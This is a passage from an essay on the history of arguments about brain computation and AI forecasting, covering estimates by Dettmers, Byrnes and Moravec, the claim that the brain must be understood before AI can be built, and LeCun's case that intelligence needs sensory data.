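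Multiplied together, these reductions cut the computation by a factor of around 60,000, which Byrnes gave as about 50,000. He asked readers not to treat Dettmers's figure divided by 50,000 as his own estimate, because he was only arguing that 10²¹ was wrong. For an actual estimate, he deferred to Carlsmith. He acknowledged that he had never simulated a neuron himself. In December 2025 he added a note that he no longer endorsed many details in the opening part of his post but was more confident than ever about this part.

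Dettmers could still point to the biological details his estimate left out. Byrnes replied that a complicated mechanism may do a simple job. For example, neuroscientists have struggled for generations to understand the circuits that neurons use to produce rhythms, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code using a sine function.

The brain's energy use is another reason to doubt the figure. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. At 10²¹ operations a second, it could erase only about seven bits per operation even if it wasted no energy. Biologists think it wastes a great deal, and one estimate that Carlsmith cites puts the energy use of synapses and cells at 100,000 to 100 million times the minimum. This does not prove the figure wrong,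 because some computations can in principle avoid erasing bits.

### Dettmers's figure and the machines of 2026

Dettmers also had to estimate how fast computers would improve. The fastest supercomputer of 2015, China's Tianhe-2, scored about 34 petaflops (34 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) on the usual speed test. Dettmers rejected that figure because the test moves little data, and moving data is what slows down most real programs. He used a harsher test, HPCG, on which Tianhe-2 scored 0.58 petaflops, about 1 percent of its theoretical peak.

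Going from 0.58 × 10¹⁵ to 1.075 × 10²¹ takes 21 doublings. Dettmers gave three dates for reaching the higher figure: 2037, 2053 with a doubling every 1.8 years, and 2078 with a doubling every three years. He attributed the first date to Moore's law, the trend towards ever denser chips, but it requires a doubling almost every year. He thought 2078 might be quite accurate. He also considered a date after 2100 possible, because he believed that the brain does more than he had counted and that deep learning runs worse than the HPCG benchmark.

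In July 2025 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, a new data centre in Memphis for his company xAI, would get 550,000 chips in its first batch. Nvidia rates chips of that generation at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each on the 16-bit numbers commonly used to train AI. Together they would have a peak of about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than Dettmers's figure for the brain.

That comparison isn't fair, because Dettmers counted practical speed, not peak speed. HPCG, on which Tianhe-2 reached only 1 percent of its peak, is a poor predictor of deep learning speed. At 1 percent of its peak, the Memphis site would fall short of Dettmers's figure by a factor of nearly eighty. But Meta reported using about 40 percent of peak speed when it trained its Llama 3 models on 16,000 chips. At that rate, the Memphis site would sustain about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, half of what Dettmers thought the brain needs, more than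 ten years before his earliest date.

Dettmers forecast HPCG, the test he had picked, fairly well. In June 2025 the best HPCG score was 17.4 petaflops, thirty times Tianhe-2's. That is about five doublings in ten years, between his second and third assumptions. But he wrongly expected deep learning to do even worse than HPCG. Chip designers built faster memory and faster links between chips, programmers found ways to move less data during training, and companies spent far more on machines than any government had spent on a supercomputer. He still stood by the post in 2021, and in 2025 he made a different argument, about the physical limits of chips.

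### The brain's cost as an upper bound

Even if Dettmers had been right about every factor, his conclusion wouldn't follow, because the computing power needed to simulate a brain is only an upper bound on the amount needed for intelligence. His lower bound of 10²¹ applied to a full simulation. A program that works nothing like a brain might need far less.

Dettmers anticipated the objection that better algorithms than the brain's exist, and found it arrogant. He wrote that evolution had worked on the brain for hundreds of millions of years, and that food was so scarce that any waste would have seriously hurt animals' chances of survival. He also complained that nobody could disprove the claim, only confirm it by finding such algorithms.

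This is a reasonable ground for doubting an optimist who promises a method that needs less computing power, but it doesn't help a sceptic, who has to show that no such method exists. One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that evolution had to produce a brain that runs on 20 watts and fits through a birth canal, limits that an engineer with a warehouse and a power station can ignore. Evolution also had to build the brain out of cells that fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas computer chips run at billions of cycles a second.

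The sceptic's argument would be stronger if the brain were close to the best possible design for at least some of its tasks. The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected this to be true of some, and that those tasks would use most of the brain's resources. If he is right, matching the brain on every task may not take much less computing power than the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate the question, and nobody has proved that the brain is close to optimal for any task.

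Another reader suggested a lower bound based on how fast a person can simulate a computer. A person working through a program with pencil and paper executes less than one instruction a second. Given the same program, a patient person could do by hand anything that a slower machine could do. The reader admitted that this bound is almost useless, because it is about 21 orders of magnitude below Dettmers's figure.

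### Matching the brain's speed without its abilities

Optimists made the opposite mistake when they assumed that a computer as fast as the brain would be as clever as the brain. Moravec came close in 1998, when he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". He cited as evidence the progress AI researchers made after getting faster machines in the 1990s.

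The economist Robin Hanson asked in the same peer commentary whether Moravec would therefore give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire everyone else. Moravec calculated that 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations would achieve full AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same budget would each have a powerful enough supercomputer by year 14, but he didn't believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He had conceded that AI needed more than computing power, although he still thought computing power set the pace.

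*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) accurately forecast that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card for video games that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Moravec's figure for the brain. Nobody has a program that would make the card a human-level mind. One thing the card lacks is enough memory. Moravec estimated that the brain's synapses hold about 10¹⁴ bytes, about 3,000 times the card's 32 billion.

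Supercomputers had reached the same speed twenty years earlier. The fastest machine of 2008, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to do everything the brain does. By 2020 a Japanese supercomputer, Fugaku, could do about 4 × 10¹⁷. Neither had a program that could hold a sensible conversation. Forecasters who used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AI would arrive eventually had to account for the resources needed to produce such a program.

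Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that software mattered, and each gave reasons for thinking that it would follow the hardware. The difficulty of producing the software is easier to measure now that programs learn. Classifying one photograph with ResNet-152, an image network from 2015, takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP, while training the network took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. A computer just fast enough to run a human-level program could therefore be far too slow to train it.

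## The claim that the brain must be understood first, 1988–2026

A computer as fast as the brain still needs a program, and many neuroscientists and philosophers thought that programmers could learn how to write one only by studying the brain. On that view, AI has to wait until somebody understands how brains see, reason and learn.

### A human sense of similarity

Hubert Dreyfus, who had attacked AI's forecasts in 1965, returned to the subject with his brother Stuart, an engineer, when neural networks came back into fashion. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they argued that programs built from symbols and rules were failing because their designers assumed that every subject, even everyday life, has a theory. Neural networks don't need that assumption, but the brothers still doubted that they would get very far, because of the difficulty of generalising from examples to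 new cases.

A network should treat a new input as it treated earlier inputs of the same type, but this requires some way of deciding which inputs are of the same type. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16, by doubling, or with 14, by adding 2, then 4, then 6. Most people say 16 because they share a sense of what is simple. Designers got sensible answers from networks by limiting the kinds of pattern they could learn. The Dreyfuses objected that the network was then relying on the designer's judgment and would fail in any situation the designer hadn't foreseen. They wrote that a network may need the human brain's size, architecture and initial connections to generalise as people do. To learn from its own experience, they argued, it would also have to share human needs and emotions and have a humanlike body.

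Networks sometimes generalise in ways no person would. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People went by shape about 96 percent of the time, and a standard image network about 22 percent. But people's sense of what goes with what leaves traces in what they write, and a language model trained on enough of that writing continues the sequence with 16, even though its connections start as random numbers. The Dreyfuses had considered only two sources for a human sense of similarity, the designer and a humanlike brain and body. The record of what people do turned out to be another.

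### Crick's objection to backpropagation

Francis Crick, who discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, spent his later career on the brain. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he complained that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". Among other things, he objected to backpropagation, which trains a network by working backwards from the error at its output. According to *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019), he pointed out that errors would have to travel rapidly back along axons, the fibres that carry pulses away from a neuron.

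Even if errors could travel that way, the brain would face the weight transport problem. Suppose a neuron affects the output through a connection of strength 0.7. Backpropagation finds that neuron's share of an error by multiplying the error by the same 0.7 on the way back. Synapses generally carry signals in one direction, so the brain would need a second connection of equal strength and a way to keep the two equal as both change. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) adds that backpropagation separates learning from use, which brains probably don't do.

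Crick's objection was about brains, and it counts against AI only if a machine has to learn the way a brain does. In an interview, he said that ideas from the new, more brain-like style of computing were likely to become more and more useful, though nobody could be sure.

Researchers have since tried learning rules that a brain could plausibly follow. One sends errors back through fixed random connections, so the backward connections don't have to match the forward ones. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) reports that many such rules did well on handwritten digits but fell far behind backpropagation on harder tests with photographs. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), there was still no alternative that matched backpropagation across large networks, many kinds of task and existing chips. Geoffrey Hinton,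 who had spent decades looking for the brain's method, suggested in 2023 that backpropagation might be better than that method. He reasoned that GPT-4, a language model, had perhaps a trillion connections to the brain's hundred trillion, yet stored far more facts than any person knows.

Crick may also have been wrong about the brain. Some neurons respond when an event doesn't match what the animal expected, and *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* cites such responses in people, monkeys, mice and birds as a reason to think the brain uses a form of backpropagation. Neuroscientists haven't settled this, but AI developers didn't need to wait for an answer.

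### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had funded a large brain research institute. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast of a technological singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

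They expected the scientific route to be slow because of what they called the complexity brake. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so discovery doesn't speed up the way chips do. Understanding the brain was "getting harder as we learn more", they wrote, in a passage that the economist Arnold Kling reproduced in *The Complexity Brake*. Duplicating the brain would also require understanding it. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer must also know how the parts work together. They also considered building intelligence from scratch, but found the AI of 2011 brittle. A chess program couldn't play any other game, and a program full of medical knowledge couldn't work out that a tightrope walker has good balance.

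In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb made a similar argument by comparing neuroscience with astronomy. While engineers went from propellers to rockets, astronomers found that the universe was vastly larger than anyone had thought, so its edge receded faster than the rockets improved. Loeb thought neuroscientists were moving AI's goal away in the same way. But a newly discovered detail of the neuron makes AI harder only if the machine needs that detail, whereas a traveller to the edge of the universe has to cross all the newly discovered distance.

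Kurzweil replied to Allen and Greaves in the same magazine. He wrote that someone can model a pancreas by learning what one kind of cell does and then repeating it, without simulating every component of every cell. He denied that software improves slowly, citing a planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in that 43-million-fold gain, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

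Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen thought, because it has to fit in the genome. Three billion base pairs at two bits each make 750 million bytes. He estimated that this would compress to about 50 million bytes, half of which concern the brain. The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this inference a year earlier, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010). Neurons of one type share a general form, but each has its own pattern of branches, and the genome contains no blueprint for those patterns. Myers was right that nobody could derive a working brain from the genome, since the details arise as the body grows and learns.

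For machines, though, a short program that learns was enough for substantial progress. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, published code that defines and trains the smallest version of the language model GPT-2 in two files of about 300 lines each. The code relies on a large standard library for the arithmetic, and training sets the model's 124 million parameters. Such a program is close to the child machine Turing had hoped for.

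Allen and Greaves's argument therefore failed at its third route. In 2011 they had good evidence that programs built from scratch were brittle, but no reason to think such programs would stay brittle for 34 years. By 2017 AlphaZero could learn three board games with a single design, and current chatbots have no trouble with the tightrope walker example.

### Brain simulation and artificial networks

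Their doubts about the first two routes have held up well. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said in 2009 that researchers could build a working model of the human brain in ten years. In 2013 the European Union began the Human Brain Project, which Markram had proposed. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a protest against its aims and management in 2014, and its leaders turned it mainly towards shared databases, brain atlases and computing tools. The project ended in 2023 and cost about €600 million. Markram's own Blue Brain Project published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons in 2015. The simulated tissue produced patterns of activity like those of real tissue but didn't perform any task, and neither project led to capable AI.

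In *Where are the cores in this thing?* (2022), the neuroscientist Daniel Gardner writes that neuroscientists know a great deal about molecules and synapses, and about which brain regions do what, but mostly can't say what calculation a given circuit performs. A standard handbook covers the anatomy of more than a hundred small circuits but rarely describes what they compute. Gardner observes that in the same decades engineers built powerful artificial networks with designs unlike the brain's. ChatGPT appeared ten months before the Human Brain Project ended.

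### What AI borrowed

AI did take some of its ideas from the study of brains and animals. The most basic is that a system can store knowledge in the strengths of connections between many simple units. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together, and Rosenblatt built on this idea.

Convolutional networks are the clearest case of AI borrowing from neuroscience. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one place and angle, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere within a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a computer model in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network by backpropagation in 1989. These networks resemble the cortex only loosely, because they use identical weights at every position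 in the picture, while each patch of cortex has its own synapses and no known way to copy their strengths from its neighbours.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, owes more to psychologists' experiments on animals and to the mathematics of control than to anything found inside the brain. In one standard version, the learner keeps predicting how much reward is to come and corrects itself by

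error = reward received + new prediction − old prediction

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, and the algorithm later helped to explain the brain. It calculates a prediction error by adding the reward received to the new prediction and subtracting the old one. If an animal predicts a reward of 0.5, and a light raises its prediction to 0.9 before any food arrives, the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the light alone produces a positive error. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that certain dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys fire much as the formula predicts.

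The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, came from work on machine translation at Google in 2017. For each token, the network scores how relevant every earlier token is, then mixes in information from them in proportion to the scores. The designers called this attention, but they chose it largely because it suited the chips. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, which leaves chips idle, while a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training. It also keeps a separate record of every token in the passage, which no human reader does, and its training by backpropagation on trillions of tokens has no known counterpart in the brain.

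### Building without understanding

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued from this kind of history that building researchers' own understanding of a subject into programs had repeatedly helped at first. Those programs then lost to general methods that could use more computing. In the 1970s, for example, speech recognition programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones. Sutton thought the contents of minds were too complicated to write down, so researchers should build in only search and learning, the methods that can discover them.

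The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within days that convolutional networks are a product of human insight into vision, and that people had also designed the networks and collected the training pictures. Brooks was right that designers still contribute, but their contributions have become much more general and did not require them to know how a brain recognises a cat.

Byrnes, who had rebutted Dettmers's estimate, separates a learning algorithm from what it learns. Engineers know how a network's training program works because they wrote it, but they can explain little of what goes on inside the trained network. Most neuroscientists study adult brains, which have already done much of their learning, so most of what they are trying to explain is irrelevant to designing an AI. Byrnes thinks the brain's learning algorithm is worth studying and will help people build AI, but that understanding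 it is a far smaller task than understanding the whole brain.

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the 6502, a 1975 chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games, and studied it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. Removing some transistors stopped Donkey Kong but not the other games. In a brain, a similar result might have suggested that certain cells were specific to Donkey Kong. The methods didn't reveal how the chip works, although a small team had designed it and engineers understand it completely.

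### The comparison with flight

Edward Fredkin of MIT gave the best-known short version of the argument in 1977: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport (2023) quotes the remark in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, developed the argument at length in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021).

Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic around 1900 who says that birds are too complicated, mysterious and efficient for anyone to build a flying machine soon. But evolution produces complicated and mysterious designs even where a simple one would work, because its designs don't have to be understandable. Extra power can also make up for a poor design. Aeroplanes arrived soon after engines could match a bird's power for their weight, and Kokotajlo suggests that computing power may play the same role in AI. Moravec had made much the same comparison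 in 1976. Kokotajlo thinks a sceptic who appeals to the brain has a real argument if they name a particular ability, show that AI needs it and give a reason why developers won't soon have it.

The history of flight supports Fredkin, with some qualifications. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards keep their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and he and his brother Orville built wings that twisted. When published figures for lift seemed wrong, they tested up to 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel. They needed careful measurements of wings, which is more than Fredkin's remark suggests, but they didn't need to understand birds. AI developers likewise measure how error falls as networks grow, without a theory of why it does.

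Engineers built steam engines a century before anyone had a science of heat, but nobody built a nuclear reactor before physicists discovered fission in 1938. Trial and error works when partial success is visible. A slightly better wing lifts slightly more, but an experimenter learns almost nothing from a pile of uranium without the right materials around it. Training a neural network on ordinary data is like improving a wing, because the error falls a little at a time. Backpropagation fails to learn a secret parity, which is whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, because a partly correct guess at the subset does no better than chance. Inventions made without theory therefore don't prove that trial and error can produce every mental ability.

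Flight is also a single ability that anyone can check. The Wrights' first flight lasted 12 seconds, which was enough to show that their machine could fly, and aeroplanes count as flying even though they can't perch like birds. Human-level AI requires many abilities, so a system that lacks a large part of them isn't human-level, however good it is at the rest.

One objection to the bird analogy is that AI has turned out to resemble the brain more than the analogy implies. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* reports that networks trained to classify images or navigate develop internal responses similar to those in the corresponding brain areas. A forum essay, *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, goes further and claims that machine learning has basically worked out much of how the cortex functions. If so, researchers still didn't have to understand the brain first, because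 the resemblance appeared during training and they noticed it afterwards.

### A system that mathematics cannot model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at Buffalo, have the most ambitious current version of the claim. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* appeared in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. They say that human-level AI is impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university, reconstructs the first edition's argument roughly as follows:

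1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Such an emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

They define a complex system partly as one whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and whose past averages are a poor guide to what it will do next. In their view, data from such a system can't give a learner a representative sample of its future behaviour, and the errors of an approximate model grow exponentially. They give fluid turbulence as one of the simplest examples.

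Rapaport finds that the fourth step treats two claims as one: that nobody now knows how to model such systems, and that nobody ever could. A proof of the second would have to resemble Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite that proof as their standard but offer no comparable proof. Their evidence supports the first claim, and they repeatedly write of "existing" or "known" mathematics. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but say that leading scientists have ruled out the revolution that AI would need.

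Rapaport also rejects the second step. Simulating someone's ability to add means getting the same answers by any method, while emulating it means following the same procedure. He argues that AI needs only simulation, and that its performance needs only to fall within the wide human range. People get by with incomplete models of the world and would be overwhelmed if they had to take in everything. He compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

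Growing errors matter less than Landgrebe and Smith suppose, as weather simulations show. Forecasts of particular storms become useless after about two weeks because small errors multiply. Yet the same kind of simulation, run for a simulated century, keeps producing realistic storms and seasons. Similarly, a machine that converses has to say something a sensible person might say, even if no actual person would have said exactly that.

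Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation taken as a whole. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the book. Rapaport doesn't think ChatGPT understands what it writes, but he grants that it arguably responds appropriately.

Their stronger argument is about reliability. Nobody can prove that a system trained on examples will behave well in every situation, and they say that driverless cars need the certainty of a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't offer that certainty either, and that the number of serious accidents is what matters. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re and the driverless-taxi company Waymo studied 25 million driverless miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than they would expect from human drivers.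 The cars drove only in a few cities that Waymo had mapped in advance, so the study doesn't show how they would do everywhere.

### Abilities that models still lack

More recent critics tend to name a particular ability they think AI lacks, as Kokotajlo had asked. The most common is continual learning, which means continuing to learn from experience after training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that language models are poor substitutes for employees mainly because they don't improve on the job as a person does over months. Sutton made a related complaint that year. Karpathy compared the transformer to a piece of cortex and said developers had yet to build counterparts to other parts of the brain, such as the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events.

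In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network one set of addition facts and then another, and it quickly lost the first because both lessons adjusted the same weights. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids this because the hippocampus stores new events quickly, then replays them so that the cortex can absorb them slowly, mixed in with older memories.

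Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters when training ends, but they partly make up for this in other ways. A model can write notes to a file and read them later, or keep the whole of a long task in its context, and developers can train it again on new material mixed with old. None of these methods depends on knowing how the hippocampus works. Researchers can test whether the methods together match what a person gains from a year in a job by measuring how well the systems perform, without first explaining the brain.

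Neuroscience could still prove useful to AI. Gardner thinks networks closer to the brain's design might solve further problems of the kind the brain evolved to solve. That is a reason to fund neuroscience, but it is a much weaker claim than Allen and Greaves's. Karpathy thought in 2025 that developers would need about ten years to work out the missing pieces.

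## The claim that intelligence needs a lifetime of sensory data, 1988–2026

When critics name an ability that AI lacks, they have often chosen the physical skills of small children. In the 1980s, programs already played good chess, but no machine could reliably cross a cluttered room and pick up a toy, as a toddler can. Some critics concluded that intelligence grows out of seeing, touching and moving, and that a machine trained only on symbols or text could never have much of it.

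### Moravec's paradox and Brooks's robots

Hans Moravec, who had argued in 1976 that computers were too slow to see, popularized the observation in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. In *The Universal Robot* he recalled that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

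Moravec attributed the paradox to natural selection, which has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand. People find perception easy because large, well-tuned parts of the brain do it without their noticing. The paradox implies that machines will acquire perception and movement last, but not that reasoning depends on those skills.

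In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Rodney Brooks (1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must get its knowledge through sensors and build up from physical action. He based this partly on the timetable of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, mammals 250 million years ago, and people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can move about and survive in a changing world.

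He also had robots, including Herbert, which wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. It had no central plan. Its arm began to search when the wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, so it would also take a can that somebody held out to it.

One weakness of the evolutionary argument is that a machine need not acquire skills in the order evolution did. The time evolution took shows only how hard a skill was for evolution to find. Brooks considered a version of this objection, that symbols were the key invention and researchers could start with them. He answered that robots relying on symbols performed worse than his. That is good evidence about robots, but a program that only reads and writes has no sensors or motors that its symbols must work with.

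Brooks called his hypothesis empirical, and the evidence on language went against it. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he granted that large language models had become proficient with language without the grounding in experience that researchers had expected them to need. He included himself among those this had astonished.

### Counting a child's bytes

Yann LeCun, who trained early convolutional networks and later became chief AI scientist at Meta, put numbers on the claim. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, compared the text that trains a language model with what a child has seen by the age of four:

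16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The text came to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. The child had taken in about 50 times more data. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from the same month, LeCun attributes the estimate of waking hours to developmental psychologists and gives the data rate for both eyes as about 20 megabytes a second.

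LeCun (2025) used a tenth of the earlier rate per fibre. He kept the lower rate in *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University.

| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Bytes of text | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Child's waking hours | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Bytes through the eyes | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
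| Child's total divided by text | about 50 | about 1.2 |

The lower rate is more accurate. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, or a little over one byte per fibre per second. The child's fiftyfold advantage in data has shrunk to almost nothing, partly because LeCun corrected the rate and partly because developers now train models on more text.

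Bytes are also a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from data. A sentence reporting that a glass fell off a table and broke takes about 40 bytes, while a film of the event takes millions, most of which record irrelevant details such as the wallpaper. Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, raised a similar objection, telling LeCun that language is already highly compressed. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive, and that much of what they do, such as building something out of wood, involves mental models with little connection to words.

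His second answer, which Le (2025) reproduces in *Model Distillation*, is that video is more redundant than text, but a system that learns by predicting missing parts of its data needs redundancy. This is true, since nobody can learn to predict random noise. But noise can have as many bytes as any other data, so his answer implies that a count of bytes doesn't show how much a learner can gain.

The result depends heavily on what one counts. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, whether typing, playing video games or solving puzzles. At that rate, 16,000 hours comes to about 70 million bytes, and the language model has received over a million times more data than the child. The 10-bit estimate measures action and probably understates learning, but it is no more arbitrary than counting every pulse in the optic nerve.

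### What blind people know

Whatever the right count of sensory data is, human intelligence doesn't require the visual part, because people born blind are intelligent without it. About 30,000 nerve fibres run from each ear, and some 230,000 carry touch from the skin. Together they number about 15 percent of the fibres in the optic nerves. At one byte per fibre per second, a blind four-year-old has received less than a fifth as many bytes as LeCun's language model. This figure is rough, since fibres from the ear fire faster than most.

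In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a girl blind from birth, who used "look" and "see" sensibly by the age of three. Asked to look up, she raised her hands. When told she could touch a table but not look at it, she tapped it, and when told she could now look, she explored it with her hands. In 2019 Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults what animals look like. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but agreed less about colour. People can infer much of this knowledge, since anyone who knows that a creature is a bird can work out that it has feathers.

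The byte count therefore doesn't support the idea that a mind needs some experience of a world, but the idea could still be true. Blind children touch things and move around, and LeCun told Fridman that the world could even be a simulated one.

### What text taught machines about the physical world

In an earlier interview, in January 2022, LeCun said that no text explains that an object lying on a table moves with it when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn this. ChatGPT appeared that November, running on a model trained on text, and people soon found that it could answer such questions.

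PIQA, a test by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, has thousands of questions about everyday physical problems, each with two possible answers. One question is how to lift an egg yolk with an empty plastic bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, and the wrong one is to keep pushing. People got 95 percent right, and the best models when the test was published got about three-quarters. GPT-3, which was trained only on text, scored 83 percent in 2020. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that the internal numbers of Llama 2, another model trained on text, encode the approximate locations of places named in its input.

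The models learned this, like the size of a toy box, from the writing of people who had eyes and hands. Language models therefore depend on other people's sensory experience, which they receive in summarized form.

Senses may still make learning more efficient. Frank (2023), a psychologist who studies how children learn language, estimates that large language models receive between a thousand and a hundred thousand times more language than children do. One possible explanation for the gap is that a child can connect the word "cup" to a cup. If that is right, a learner without senses needs far more text, which developers could supply.

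LeCun's 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models are not good for. By April 2026 he was asking why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table. Six months later OpenAI's AI found the multiplication method that beat a bound most experts had thought optimal. The newest models have also trained on images and practice problems, so their abilities don't come from text alone. But none of them had a body or a childhood, and the claim that a machine needs these has failed for language, mathematics and programming.

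### LeCun's alternative

LeCun thinks machines will eventually surpass people in intelligence, but that language models are the wrong route. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, then raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a new company he founded in Paris. He advises researchers who want human-level AI not to work on language models at all.

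AMI builds world models. He describes such a model as taking the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicting the next state (quoted in Brown University, 2026). A robot with a good world model could try out actions in it and carry out the action with the best predicted result.

LeCun thinks the method behind language models won't produce a world model from video. A language model gives a probability to every token in a fixed list, but there is no list of all possible video frames. When a camera pans across a room, nobody can predict the pattern on the carpet coming into view, and a network that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun's design, JEPA, has one network that turns a scene into a short numerical summary and another that predicts the summary of what comes next, so the system can leave out unpredictable details such as the carpet's pattern.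 However, the first network could learn to give every scene the same summary, which would make the predictions always correct but useless. Some versions prevent this with a penalty that forces the summaries to differ. Others, including the V-JEPA models for video, train the network to match the summaries of a second copy of itself that changes more slowly.

At Meta, LeCun and colleagues trained one such model, V-JEPA 2, on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the waking life of a four-year-old. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were new to it. This is impressive for so little robot data, but a four-year-old can do far more.

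Raw video isn't scarce either. In his slides, LeCun equates a child's 16,000 hours with 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube. If machines lack a child's understanding of the world, the cause is more likely the learning method, or the fact that video doesn't let the viewer act. A 1963 experiment suggests that acting matters. Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their paws by sight.

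### The 100,000-year data gap

Robotics is the best case for the claim because data about physical action is scarce. Goldberg estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (*Science Robotics*, 2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that train a large model. A robot has to learn from video paired with the commands that moved its motors, and the largest such collection he knew of held about one year of data. He calculated that a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years at that rate of collection.

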